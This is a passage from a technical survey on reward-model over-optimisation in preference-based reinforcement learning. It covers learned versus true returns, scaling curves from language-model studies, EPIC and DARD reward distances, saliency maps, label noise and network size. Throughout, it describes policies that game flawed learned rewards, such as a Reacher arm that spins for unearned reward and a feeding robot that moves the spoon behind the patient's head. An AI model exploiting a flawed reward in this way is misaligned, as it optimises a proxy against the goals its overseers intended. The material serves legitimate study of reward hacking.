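With 780 comparisons, the learned reward gives $\pi_L$ a higher return than the control (1,608 against 1,101), although the true return of $\pi_L$ is less than half that of the control. This is reward misidentification, because the reward model ranks the two policies in the wrong order despite predicting 97.1% of held-out comparisons correctly.

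With 52,326 comparisons, the true return of $\pi_L$ is even lower, but the reward model ranks the policies correctly, giving 816 to the control and 191 to $\pi_L$. The low return therefore comes from poor optimisation, although the true return alone would suggest that the most data had produced the worst reward model. Tien and colleagues also attribute the failure to optimisation. They expect that longer training with better-tuned settings would produce a good policy, but they did not test this.

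The middle row is inconclusive because its two learned returns differ by about 1%, and a different random seed could easily reverse their order. Learned returns also cannot be compared across rows, because each row uses a different reward model with its own scale.

There are two other reasons for caution. The largest dataset has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest but only eight times as many episodes, so its coverage grew much less than its number of comparisons. The dataset also includes episodes from an expert trained on the true reward. The reward model was therefore fitted to behaviour much like the control's, so its score for the control is probably more reliable than its score for $\pi_L$.

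HalfCheetah was the exception. On Reacher, a lunar lander and two assistive-robot tasks, the policy with the lower true return had the higher learned return at every dataset size. On Reacher with 52,326 comparisons, $\pi_L$ had a learned return of 45.0 and a true return of −42.7, compared with 3.4 and −5.6 for the control. Tien and colleagues attribute the difference to HalfCheetah's simple reward, which depends almost entirely on forward velocity, which the reward model receives directly as an input.

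A policy can earn a good true return even when the reward model is wrong. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks three states A, B, C and the model ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either ranking, so the mistake matters only if A becomes unreachable. A policy trained while the reward model was being fitted can also do well even though the finished model fails to train a new one. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by training new policies on the finished reward models.

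### Curves over the course of training

Four scores describe the end of training. The checkpoint records show when the two returns separated and whether the true return was ever good.

The best-known curves of this kind come from language models. Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score, their stand-in for the true reward, against the distance the policy had moved from its starting point, $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$. The gold score rose and then fell. They fitted one formula for reinforcement learning and another for best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score:

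$$R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$$

A larger $\alpha$ makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger $\beta$ makes it decline earlier. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, for instance, the gold score peaks at 1.8 when $d\approx4.5$, a KL divergence of about 20, and the whole gain is gone by $d\approx12$. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$.

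Gao and colleagues chose these formulas empirically, by trying out different forms, and they note that the one for reinforcement learning probably fails near $d=0$, where its slope is infinite. They never found a satisfactory formula for the proxy score. But they settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. They also found that reinforcement learning reaches a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between algorithms.

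Later work extended the curves to other settings, again with language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Gao and colleagues had found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

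$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

Moving further from the initial policy than a budget of about $\log M$ brings no more gain and risks over-optimisation. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only about 41%. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variance in the experiments. However, the theory gives every response an independent random reward, which does not match a robot whose neighbouring states have similar rewards.

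Nobody appears to have published a comparable fit for a reward model on a MuJoCo task, although one may exist. The horizontal axis, distance from the initial policy, would also mean something different there. A language model is already competent when training against a reward model starts, but a MuJoCo policy usually starts from random weights, so much of its early movement is ordinary learning.

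Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) report the closest measured curves in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. They added a spurious bonus to the rewards of Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the bonus simulates a faulty speed sensor, and the robot receives it when running fast with its front end close to the ground. In one of their baselines, they fitted a reward model to the rewards observed under a random policy, froze it, and trained a new policy on it. They plotted the model's predicted return, the return including the bonus, and the true return without it.

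Averaged over ten seeds, the true return on all three tasks matched that of agents trained on the true reward. On Ant, though, the predicted return tracked the inflated return instead of the true one. In the worst seed, the predicted return rose far above any achievable true return while the true return collapsed. One bad seed in ten hardly changed the average, so plots of this kind need to show individual runs. Three of the ten seeds on Ant, and three on HalfCheetah, finished with a lower true return than the worst seed trained on the true reward.

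This reward model learned from numerical rewards, and one fitted to comparisons might behave differently. Christiano and colleagues found that predicting comparisons worked much better than predicting scores on control tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies widely.

With hand-written proxies, the decline is sometimes sudden. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan and colleagues varied agents' capability, mainly by changing the size of the policy network, across nine combinations of an environment and a flawed proxy. More capable agents tended to get a lower true reward, and in four of the nine cases it dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold. A smooth trend up to the latest checkpoint therefore may not continue at the next one.

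Karwowski and colleagues explain geometrically why the true return can rise and then fall. In a finite environment, the state-action distributions that policies can produce form a convex shape with flat faces, and the learned and true returns are both linear functions on it. Steepest ascent on the learned return moves in a straight line until it reaches a face, and then it can only continue along that face. The true return may fall in this new direction even though it rose in the old one.

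Suppose the true reward is a HalfCheetah's speed minus half its leg activity, and the learned reward is speed plus leg activity. Raising speed and leg activity by one unit each adds 2 to the learned reward and 0.5 to the true reward. Once the robot reaches top speed, only leg activity can increase, and each unit adds 1 to the learned reward but subtracts 0.5 from the true reward. The learned reward gives leg activity the same wrong weight throughout, but the true reward doesn't start to fall until speed reaches its limit.

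A rise followed by a fall is only one possible shape for the true-return curve. Wahi lists others that theoretical work on language models allows, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. A plot of the return also would not reveal that a particular failure is becoming more common, since total performance can improve at the same time, as in the robot-manipulation experiments in *CriticHack* (2026).

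### Episodes that end early

Ending a Hopper episode when the robot falls gives the agent information about the task that does not come from the reward model. If a useless model gives every step a reward of 1, the agent maximises its learned return by staying up as long as possible. The true return for standing still is about 1,000, which could easily look like partial success. Training one policy on a constant reward shows how much of the true return comes from early termination alone.

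Early termination also gives the offset of the learned reward a real effect. Consider three behaviours. A Hopper can dive forward and fall after 20 steps, hop at 3 metres per second and fall after 300, or stand still for all 1,000. Suppose the model gives them −1, 1 and −0.5 per step. The comparisons leave the offset undetermined, but it decides which behaviour has the highest learned return:

| Behaviour | Steps | Learned return, offset −2 | Learned return, offset 0 | Learned return, offset +2 |
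|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dive and fall | 20 | **−60** | −20 | 20 |
| Hop fast, then fall | 300 | −300 | **300** | 900 |
| Stand still | 1,000 | −2,500 | −500 | **1,500** |

With a negative offset, the reward at every step is negative, so the best policy is to end the episode at once. With a large positive offset, the best policy is to stand still. Under the true reward, the best policy is to hop fast, which earns about 4 points per step and 1,200 in total, against 1,000 for standing still. An experimenter who normalises the reward to a mean of zero may unintentionally pick one of these three versions.

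Christiano and colleagues replaced termination with a penalty so that the agent could learn about the task only from the labels. Fixed-length episodes also make the offset harmless again. The control policy needs the same modified task, or the four scores will mix the effect of the reward with the effect of termination.

The true return can be low even when the gait is good. *Bellman Meets Lyapunov* (2026) used a Hopper benchmark whose reward is zero whenever the torso is outside a narrow band of heights. The trained robot hopped upright in all ten evaluations, but some runs scored zero because it hopped with its torso outside that band. It also travelled about 40% faster than the policy trained on the benchmark's reward. The zero-scoring runs have a low true return by the definition used here, and only the video shows that the gait is fine.

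### Missing positions and shifting scales

HalfCheetah's reward uses the average speed over one step, computed from the horizontal position. The standard observation leaves out that position but includes the instantaneous horizontal velocity, which is usually close to the average. The two can differ when a foot hits the ground or pushes off partway through the step.

A reward model can in principle infer how far the robot moves without being given its position. On flat ground the physics do not depend on where the robot is, so the other observations and the torques determine the distance. But the model then has to approximate part of the physics instead of subtracting one position from another. The version of HalfCheetah in seals, a suite of tasks designed for reward learning, includes the position, so a model that receives both the current and the next observation can compute the speed exactly.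 Without the position, some of the reward model's error may come from its inputs, and more comparisons may not remove it.

Normalisation makes the learned return hard to compare across checkpoints. If an experimenter shifts the learned reward at every checkpoint so that its mean over recent behaviour is zero, a HalfCheetah that speeds up from 2 to 8 metres per second will show no change in learned return. Refitting the model on new comparisons can also change the scale of the reward, so the learned return may rise even if the policy has not changed.

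The remedy is to save every reward model along with every policy and later rescore all the policies with one fixed model, using its raw output. To compare different models, Gao and colleagues shifted each one so that the initial policy had an average score of zero. For control tasks with fixed-length episodes, the control policy can supply a unit as well:

$$\text{relative learned return}=\frac{\hat J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi_0)}{\hat J(\pi_T)-\hat J(\pi_0)}$$

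where $\pi_0$ is the untrained policy. A value of 1 means that $\pi$ has the same learned return as the control. If $\pi$ reaches 3 while its true return is well below the control's, the reward model is at fault. If the denominator is zero or negative, the model does not even rank the control above an untrained robot, and the ratio is meaningless.

### Comparing the reward functions directly

All of the measurements so far depend on which policies the optimiser happened to find. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues introduced, compares two reward functions without training any policy. It first removes potential shaping from each function. For a reward $r(s,a,s')$, the shaping-free version is

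$$C(r)(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma r(s',A,S')-r(s,A,S')-\gamma r(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random draws of a state, an action and a next state. Suppose $r$ contains a shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. The first expectation contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s')$ and the second contributes $+\Phi(s)$, so both parts of the shaping term cancel. The constants that remain cancel too.

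The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two shaping-free rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and uncorrelated rewards have a distance of 0.71. In large state spaces, a program estimates the distance from samples. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that the program draws one batch of transitions for the correlation and a separate batch of states and actions for the averages.

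EPIC is fast, and it can catch errors that a policy trained in one environment would never run into. The regret bound that comes with it is loose. In full, it is

$$\frac{16K\,\lVert r\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert r\rVert_2$ measures the typical size of the true reward and $K$ is again the limit on the visit ratio. With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that earns a reward of typical size at every step has a discounted return of about $100\lVert r\rVert_2$. Even in the ideal case of $K=1$, the bound is larger than that unless the distance is below 1/16, which takes a correlation above 0.99.

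The result also depends on the chosen transitions, as the Mirage reward showed. Tien and colleagues computed EPIC both on the data used to fit the reward model and on the behaviour of the policy trained on it, and in some comparisons the two gave opposite rankings of the reward models. A small distance on the training data is weak evidence against over-optimisation. The distance on the trained policy's behaviour is more informative, but computing it still requires training a policy.

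EPIC ignores constant offsets, which is usually an advantage, but in the Hopper example this would hide the problem. The EPIC distance between any two of the three versions of the learned reward is zero when computed over ordinary transitions, yet one version trains the robot to fall over immediately.

Another weakness of EPIC is that it draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it can pair an upright HalfCheetah with one lying on its back a twentieth of a second later. A hand-written reward can handle such a transition, but a neural network fitted to real movement may return almost anything. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), Wulfe and colleagues point out that EPIC therefore evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution. Their alternative, DARD (dynamics-aware reward distance), uses a model of the environment to draw next states that could plausibly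 follow, which keeps the evaluations closer to realistic transitions. DARD requires such a model, but in MuJoCo the simulator can serve as one. DARD still averages over a chosen set of transitions, so it can miss an error that only the trained policy reaches.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

A discriminator can estimate how different the trained policy's behaviour is from the reward model's training data. It is a classifier that receives a state and action and predicts which of the two sources they came from. Write $p$ for the distribution of the training data and $q$ for that of the policy. With equal numbers of examples from each, the log-odds of a perfect classifier are $\log\big(p(s,a)/q(s,a)\big)$. Their average over the training data is exactly the KL divergence:

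$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb E_{p}\left[\log\frac{p(s,a)}{q(s,a)}\right]$$

Averaging the negated log-odds over the policy's data gives the divergence in the other direction. Tien and colleagues added the two divergences. They used 50 episodes from each source and split the episodes into training and validation sets before breaking them into individual time steps. Otherwise, nearly identical neighbouring steps could have ended up in both sets.

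Their estimates range from under 5 to nearly 90, and the large ones are best read as "almost no overlap". If a total of 60 divides evenly between the two directions, the average log-odds are 30, which means that a typical training example is about ten trillion times as likely under one distribution as under the other. Fifty Reacher episodes contain only 2,500 time steps, far too few to establish such a ratio. The estimate then depends mostly on how confident the classifier became, which depends on its size and how long it trained.

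A large divergence also doesn't show that anything went wrong, since the reward model may be accurate outside its training data. The estimate helps explain a failure already identified from the four scores. If $\pi_L$ has a high learned return, a low true return and a large divergence, the reward model was probably extrapolating. If the divergence is small, the more likely causes are bad labels, missing inputs or errors where the data is sparse.

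### Finding what the reward model responds to

Gradient saliency maps show which inputs the learned reward depends on. Tien and colleagues ran the trained policy for one episode, passed each step through the frozen reward model, and computed the gradient $\partial\hat r/\partial(s,a)$ by backpropagation. Each entry measures how much the reward would change if one input increased slightly. They also recorded how much each input varied over the episode, because an input with a small gradient can still affect the reward substantially if the policy can change that input a lot.

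Reacher shows why both are needed. The learned reward rose slightly with the arm's angular velocity, following a weak correlation in the data. The policy learned to spin the arm, which can turn fast enough for even a small gradient to add a large reward. If the gradient were 0.02 per radian per second, for example, spinning at 50 radians per second would add a full point to every step.

In the assistive-feeding task, the gradient of the learned reward should have changed sign once the spoon passed the patient's mouth. It stayed nearly constant, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved behind the patient's head.

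On HalfCheetah, the correct reward gradients are known almost exactly, up to a common scale factor. The gradient should be constant and positive for forward velocity, $-0.2a_i$ for each torque $a_i$, and close to zero for every other input. A large gradient for the angle of the back foot would be suspicious.

It would not prove a fault, though, because potential shaping can produce gradients on posture without changing the optimal policy, and saliency maps, unlike EPIC, do not remove the shaping. A gradient also describes only small changes around the states in one episode. When several inputs move together, as joint angles and velocities do in any regular gait, the network can spread its response among them in many ways that fit the data equally well. A saliency map is therefore better for suggesting a cause than for confirming one. Confirming it requires removing the suspect input, refitting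 the reward model, training a new policy and computing the four scores again.

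## Reward-model inputs, label noise and network size

Comparing learned and true returns can show that a reward model is at fault, but not which design decision caused the fault. Tien and colleagues tested the likely causes separately by varying the model's inputs, label reliability, network size and the number of comparisons. They started from conditions that ought to favour the reward model: error-free synthetic labels, inputs containing everything needed to compute the true reward, and 52,326 comparisons.

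### Accurate models and poor policies

The main experiment covers three tasks. Reacher is the two-jointed MuJoCo arm. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a patient's arm. Feeding and Itch Scratching come from Assistive Gym, a suite of simulated care tasks separate from MuJoCo, and have many more inputs than Reacher.

The reward model had two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and each comparison was between two whole episodes rather than short segments. Tien and colleagues froze the fitted model and trained a policy on it for a million steps, using SAC (soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm) on Reacher and PPO on the other two tasks. The table shows averages over three seeds. In each pair of numbers, the first is for the policy trained on the learned reward and the second is for the control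 trained on the true reward.

| Task | Test accuracy | Learned return | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

All three rows show reward misidentification, whereas HalfCheetah showed it clearly only with the smallest dataset. The errors are also large. On Reacher, the learned returns differ by 41.6 points, which under the Bradley–Terry formula means odds of about $10^{18}$ to one in favour of the worse policy.

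### How the Reacher arm learned to spin

The Reacher reward model receives 13 numbers. The true reward uses five of them: the three coordinates of the vector between fingertip and target, and the two torques. The other eight are the sines and cosines of the joint angles, the target's coordinates and the angular velocities of the two joints. The spinning developed in three steps:

1. The weak correlation between joint speed and reward in the training episodes gave the fitted model a small positive gradient on both angular velocities.
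2. Reinforcement learning raised the speed. The distance to the target cannot fall below zero, so reaching offers a limited gain, but the speed term keeps growing for as long as the arm can accelerate.
3. The arm folded up and spun far faster than in the training episodes. The comparisons had nothing to teach the model about such speeds, so its score there was an extrapolation.

The first step hardly affects held-out accuracy. If the gradient is again 0.02, two training episodes whose average speeds differ by 2 radians per second differ by only 2 points of learned return over 50 steps, too little to reverse most comparisons. Spinning at 50 radians per second adds 50 points over the same number of steps.

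The training episodes included folded arms, and the model correctly ranked them below successful reaches. It gave this posture a high score only when the arm was also spinning, so someone who inspected those comparisons would have concluded that the model scored folded arms correctly.

Tien and colleagues found two further errors in the gradients. The model rewarded an increase in one coordinate of the fingertip's offset from the target, and it rewarded torque at the second joint, which the true reward penalises. The torque error probably cost a lot. The arm is about 0.2 metres long and the target is within 0.2 metres of its base, so distance can cost at most about 20 points in a 50-step episode. More than half of the −42.7 must therefore be control cost. (The version of Reacher in this experiment charges the full squared torque, ten times the weight in the current Gymnasium version.)

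### A relevant input with the wrong shape

On Feeding, the main error involved an input that the true reward does use. Let $d$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth, negative once the spoon has passed it. The distance part of the true reward behaves like $-|d|$. In nearly every training episode, the spoon approaches from the front, where $|d|=d$, so a reward of $-d$ fits the comparisons just as well. If the spoon is 20 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct term is −0.2 and the learned one is +0.2. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it.

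In Itch Scratching, the reward model made both kinds of error. It used the signed difference on one axis and gave too much weight to the torques of two joints. The robot turned the last section of its arm in circles while trying to keep the end near the itch.

The two errors need different remedies. Deleting the speed inputs would stop the Reacher model from rewarding speed. The Feeding model must keep the spoon's position as an input, so its remedy is to add either comparisons that show the spoon behind the head or an input that gives the absolute distance.

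### Irrelevant inputs

Tien and colleagues removed the inputs that the true reward does not use and refitted the reward models. On Reacher, the policy improved greatly. They also removed the inputs a few at a time and found that the more they left in, the worse the policy performed, in an almost linear relationship. Held-out accuracy rose slightly without the irrelevant inputs, so the comparisons contained some evidence against using them.

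The joint angles and the target's coordinates, though called "irrelevant", carry information about the reward because together they determine where the fingertip is relative to the target. They give the network a second, less direct way to predict the reward. Only someone who knows the reward formula can be sure that these inputs are unnecessary, and in a real application nobody has the formula.

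On Feeding, removing the irrelevant inputs did not help, as one would expect from the signed-distance error. The estimated KL divergence between the reward model's training data and the policy's behaviour rose from 4.7 to 7.0. On Itch Scratching, the divergence fell from 18.7 to 8.6, but the policy still failed.

Inputs that the agent cannot exploit can also lower true returns. Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, added inputs of pure random noise to five tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of MuJoCo tasks. Their version of the running cheetah had 171 inputs, of which 17 were real. The agent cannot influence random noise, so it cannot collect false reward by driving a noise input to an extreme value, as the Reacher arm did with speed. With 1,000 synthetic comparisons collected during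 training, true returns still fell as the share of noise rose.

R2N, a method for learning rewards when many inputs are noise, starts by deleting 80% of the connections from the inputs to the first layer. After every 100 updates it removes the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where the gradient is largest. The connections gradually concentrate on the real inputs. On the cheetah, R2N gave significantly higher final returns than the standard method once at least 70% of the inputs were noise. It also beat the standard method at every labelling budget from 100 to 10,000 comparisons when 90% of the inputs were noise.

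Both the reward model and the policy received the noisy inputs, so these results do not isolate the effect on the reward model. When Muslimani and colleagues applied the method only to the reward model, or only to the policy and its value estimates, returns were significantly lower than when they applied it to both. Part of the original drop in returns therefore came from ordinary difficulty in learning a policy. Noise inputs that imitated the distributions of the real inputs reduced performance more than standard random noise did.

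### When comparisons cannot separate two explanations

The speed correlation on Reacher was weak, so a larger and more varied dataset could in principle correct it. When a correlation is perfect, no comparison in the training data contradicts it. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, created such a case in ManiSkill, a robot-manipulation simulator. The robot had to handle the larger of two cubes, and in the training data for each task the larger cube always had the same colour, so a model could fit every comparison by learning a rule such as "red is better".

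On the picking task, a standard preference model had an accuracy of 98% on held-out comparisons but only 54%, close to chance, after the experimenters swapped the colours. The same confound had much less effect on the other tasks, where accuracy after the swap was 83% for placing, 87% for pulling and 99% for pushing. A network can therefore learn a perfectly correlated confound instead of the intended feature, but it does not always do so.

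Hwang and colleagues trained models on 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task, and those without extra information improved only marginally with more comparisons of the same kind. Training on several tasks at once helped more, probably because the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others. Picking accuracy after the swap rose from 54% to 60% with two tasks and to 71% with four.

They then added a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model converts the reason into a vector $\psi$, and the reward model represents an episode $\tau$ by a vector $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length. The method splits off the part of the episode's vector that points in the direction of the reason,

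$$\phi_\parallel(\tau)=\frac{\phi(\tau)^\top\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi,$$

and trains the model to explain the preference with this part alone. A second term in the loss pushes the remaining part to contribute equally to the rewards of both episodes. With two tasks, picking accuracy after the swap rose to 82%, and to 91% with 2,000 comparisons per task. Attaching reasons to only a quarter of the comparisons still gave 78%.

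This shows that correct reasons can resolve an ambiguity that more comparisons cannot. However, the experimenters changed the colours, whereas on Reacher the environment stayed the same and the policy reached unfamiliar states through its own training.

### Missing inputs

Leaving out a necessary input did more damage on Feeding than including unnecessary ones. When Tien and colleagues hid information about the food, such as how many pieces had reached the mouth or the floor, the resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food.

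| Reward used for training | Inputs include the food | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | yes | 126.1 | 97% |
| Learned | no | −120.8 | 4% |
| True | no | 128.9 | 99% |

The last row distinguishes the inputs the policy needs from those the reward model needs. A policy that never observes the food can still learn to feed the patient if the reward reflects spills. A reward model that does not observe the food has to fit the preferences using its other inputs. Here it put more weight on the distance to the mouth, one joint angle and two torques.

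In this case the EPIC distance indicated a problem before any policy was trained. On the training data, the distance from the true reward was 0.165 with the food information and 0.684 without it. The second value corresponds to a correlation of only 0.06.

The first row is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, in which a policy trained on a reward model with full information succeeded only 60% of the time and had a true return of −27.4. Both results are for Feeding with all relevant inputs, so the gap of more than 150 points suggests either a difference in set-up or a lot of variation between runs.

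A reward model can fail even when its inputs contain all the information it needs. In Itch Scratching, a movement counts as a scratch if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough from the previous point of contact and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the quantities needed to check this, including those from the previous step. It still failed after Tien and colleagues enlarged the dataset and the network and removed the irrelevant inputs. Performance improved sharply when they added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred. They suspect that the model learns a few correlations that hold throughout an episode instead of a rule in which each variable matters only under certain conditions. HalfCheetah's reward is mostly forward velocity and involves no such rule.

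### Four kinds of label noise

Human labels contain mistakes, and Tien and colleagues simulated several kinds. Their labeller prefers episode B to episode A with probability

$$P(\tau_B\succ\tau_A)=\frac{e^{\beta R_\gamma(\tau_B)}}{e^{\beta R_\gamma(\tau_A)}+e^{\beta R_\gamma(\tau_B)}},\qquad R_\gamma(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t}r(s_t,a_t)$$

where $H$ is the episode length. A larger $\beta$ makes the labeller more reliable, and a $\gamma$ below 1 makes early rewards count for less. They compared an error-free labeller, with infinite $\beta$, against four others:

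| Labeller | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\beta=1$, so mistakes are common only when the returns are close |
| Myopic | $\gamma=0.99$, so the first step of a 50-step episode counts 61% as much as the last |
| Skipping | gives no answer if both episodes have a reward below a threshold |
| Mistaken | gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however obvious the pair |

The reward models fitted to the stochastic and skipping labellers had test accuracy at least as high as the one fitted to error-free labels, but the policies trained on them performed far worse. One model with 99.5% accuracy produced a worse policy than another with 98.5% accuracy that was fitted to less data. The skipping labeller never gives a wrong answer, but it skips comparisons between bad episodes, which reduces the model's coverage of bad behaviour.

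The stochastic result is the most puzzling, because this labeller was wrong on under 3% of pairs and its mistakes follow exactly the formula that the reward model assumes. Skalse and colleagues showed that such noise adds information, but their result assumes unlimited data, so it does not cover 324 episodes and a neural network. It still suggests that the wrong labels alone do not fully explain the outcome.

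Measurements of the reward models are inconclusive. On Feeding, the model fitted to stochastic labels had a lower EPIC distance than the one fitted to error-free labels on the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but a higher one on the policy's behaviour (0.164 against 0.130). This reversal would be expected if noise harms generalisation, but it is small, since all four distances correspond to correlations of about 0.95 to 0.97. On Reacher, noise increased the estimated KL divergence with 7,140 comparisons (from 6.8 to 8.9) and slightly reduced it with 52,326 (from 7.4 to 6.7).

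Random mistakes cause a different problem if they are equally likely on easy and hard pairs. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) points out that no reward function can explain the resulting labels. Suppose episodes A, B and C are in descending order of quality and the labeller is right 90% of the time on every pair. The Bradley–Terry model then needs a reward difference of $\ln 9\approx2.2$ between A and B and the same between B and C. The difference between A and C is therefore 4.4, for which the model predicts 99% agreement instead of 90%. The 2017 experiments assumed that labellers sometimes answer at random, which addresses this problem by limiting how confident the predictions can be.

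Yu compared the two patterns on a lunar-lander task, again without a reward model, at an error rate of about 25%. Random errors cut the simpler method's return from 262 to 70, while errors concentrated on near-ties left it at 258. A version with a critic, a network that estimates future returns, scored 259 even with random errors. The effect of noise therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as on which labels are wrong.

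### Noise in crowd-sourced labels

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the closest recent test on the MuJoCo runners in *PrefMoE*. They took comparisons from 100 crowd workers on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, flipped an additional 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and compared several reward models over five seeds. The scores below are averages over six datasets, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert.

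| Reward model | No extra flips | 30% extra flips |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step networks that filter suspicious labels | 67.3 | 59.8 |
| Transformer that reads the sequence of steps | 77.4 | 57.0 |
| The same transformer with four specialised output parts | 84.3 | about 74 |

A plain per-step network, the usual kind of reward model, scored 60.7 without extra label flips. The sequence model started well ahead of the filtering method but lost its lead as the noise grew. PrefMoE computes four rewards and mixes them with weights that depend on the whole segment. Yuan and colleagues argue that this lets different parts of the model specialise in different labellers' criteria. To support this, they varied the number of crowd workers. With 10 workers, the two transformers performed about equally, but a gap opened as the pool grew to 100.

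These scores measure how well a policy learns from imperfect labels, but they are a weak test of over-optimisation. The policies trained offline with an algorithm that avoids actions outside the dataset, so they had little opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors in unfamiliar states. Li's results with meaningless rewards showed that offline training can also succeed with a badly wrong reward. The paper's discussion and table also conflict on a medium-sized maze. The discussion reports that the simpler transformer narrowly won, but the table has PrefMoE ahead by 65.1 to 60.4.

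### Network size

A larger reward network can fit the comparisons more closely, but it also has more freedom where there are none. Tien and colleagues compared their standard network, with layers of 128 and 64 units, to one with three layers of 256. These are the EPIC distances from the true reward and the correlations they correspond to:

| Reward network | Training data | Policy's states |
|---|---|---|
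| 128 and 64 units | 0.233 (correlation 0.89) | 0.598 (correlation 0.28) |
| Three layers of 256 units | 0.210 (correlation 0.91) | 0.707 (correlation 0.00) |

The larger network's output is slightly closer to the true reward on the training data, but it is uncorrelated with the true reward on the states that the policies reached. The smaller network also predicts poorly on those states, though its output is still somewhat correlated with the true reward.

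The policies' true returns vary less regularly with network size. With the smallest dataset, larger networks did worse, as expected from ordinary overfitting. With the largest dataset, returns on Reacher first rose with network size and then fell below those of the smallest network. Returns improved steadily only on Feeding with the largest dataset. The KL estimates are also irregular, since in one of the Reacher comparisons the larger network had the smaller divergence.

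On Reacher, the standard network has about 10,000 adjustable weights and the larger one about 135,000, while the 324 training episodes contain 16,200 time steps. A network with that many weights can match the episode rankings in many ways that differ outside the training episodes. Small networks are not safe either, since the spinning arm came from one. Large networks are not always harmful. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, transformers beat the plain per-step network with only 2,000 comparisons, but their offline policies stayed close to the data.

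### More comparisons

The same experiments with 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons produced these true returns, with success rates in brackets. Lunar Lander, another task outside MuJoCo, has no success rate.

| Task | 780 | 7,140 | 52,326 | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −13.3 (4%) | −11.9 (5%) | −42.7 (10%) | −5.6 (83%) |
| Feeding | −153.0 (6%) | −45.4 (44%) | −27.4 (60%) | 128.9 (99%) |
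| Itch Scratching | −56.6 (0%) | −68.0 (0.3%) | −47.2 (1%) | 248.4 (97%) |
| Lunar Lander | −5,496 | −6,272 | −747 | 178.6 |

Feeding improved with each increase in dataset size. Reacher had its worst return on the largest dataset, even though its test accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6% and the arm reached the target more often. Return can fall while the success rate rises because so much of the lost return is control cost. With only three seeds, neither change on Reacher is strong evidence of a general trend. The firmer result is that 67 times as many comparisons did not bring any of the four tasks close to the control.

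One reason may be that the added comparisons were so similar to the old ones. Tien and colleagues recorded episodes at six levels of randomness, from no random actions to only random actions. If the episodes were spread evenly over the levels, about five in six pairs would compare different levels. Any input that reveals how randomly the robot was acting would then help to predict the label, even if it is unrelated to the task. More pairs from the same six levels improve accuracy without testing whether the reward model relies on such an input.

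With noisy labels, extra data appeared to hurt performance. Performance was worse with the large dataset than with the medium one, although the stochastic labeller's error rate was nearly the same on both (2.9% and 2.7%, respectively).

Language-model experiments show the opposite trend. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain still grew slowly when labels were noisy. In their theory, noise changes only the constant factor in that growth. Their proof uses comparisons of every pair in a fixed set of items, as the Reacher dataset does. Under this theory, going from 40 to 324 episodes should raise the achievable gain by about 25%. But the theory assigns an average reward to any response that was not in a comparison, so choosing one does no harm on average. A robot can do far worse than average in states it has never visited.

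The choice of pairs to compare can matter more than their number. On HalfCheetah, Yu kept 99% of the full return with about 10% of the labels by comparing all pairs of runs at every tenth step. Comparing one random pairing of the runs at every step used about 15% of the labels and kept only 81%. Yu's method has no reward model to over-optimise, so the results show how efficiently policies learn from labels.

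### How the model fits its labels

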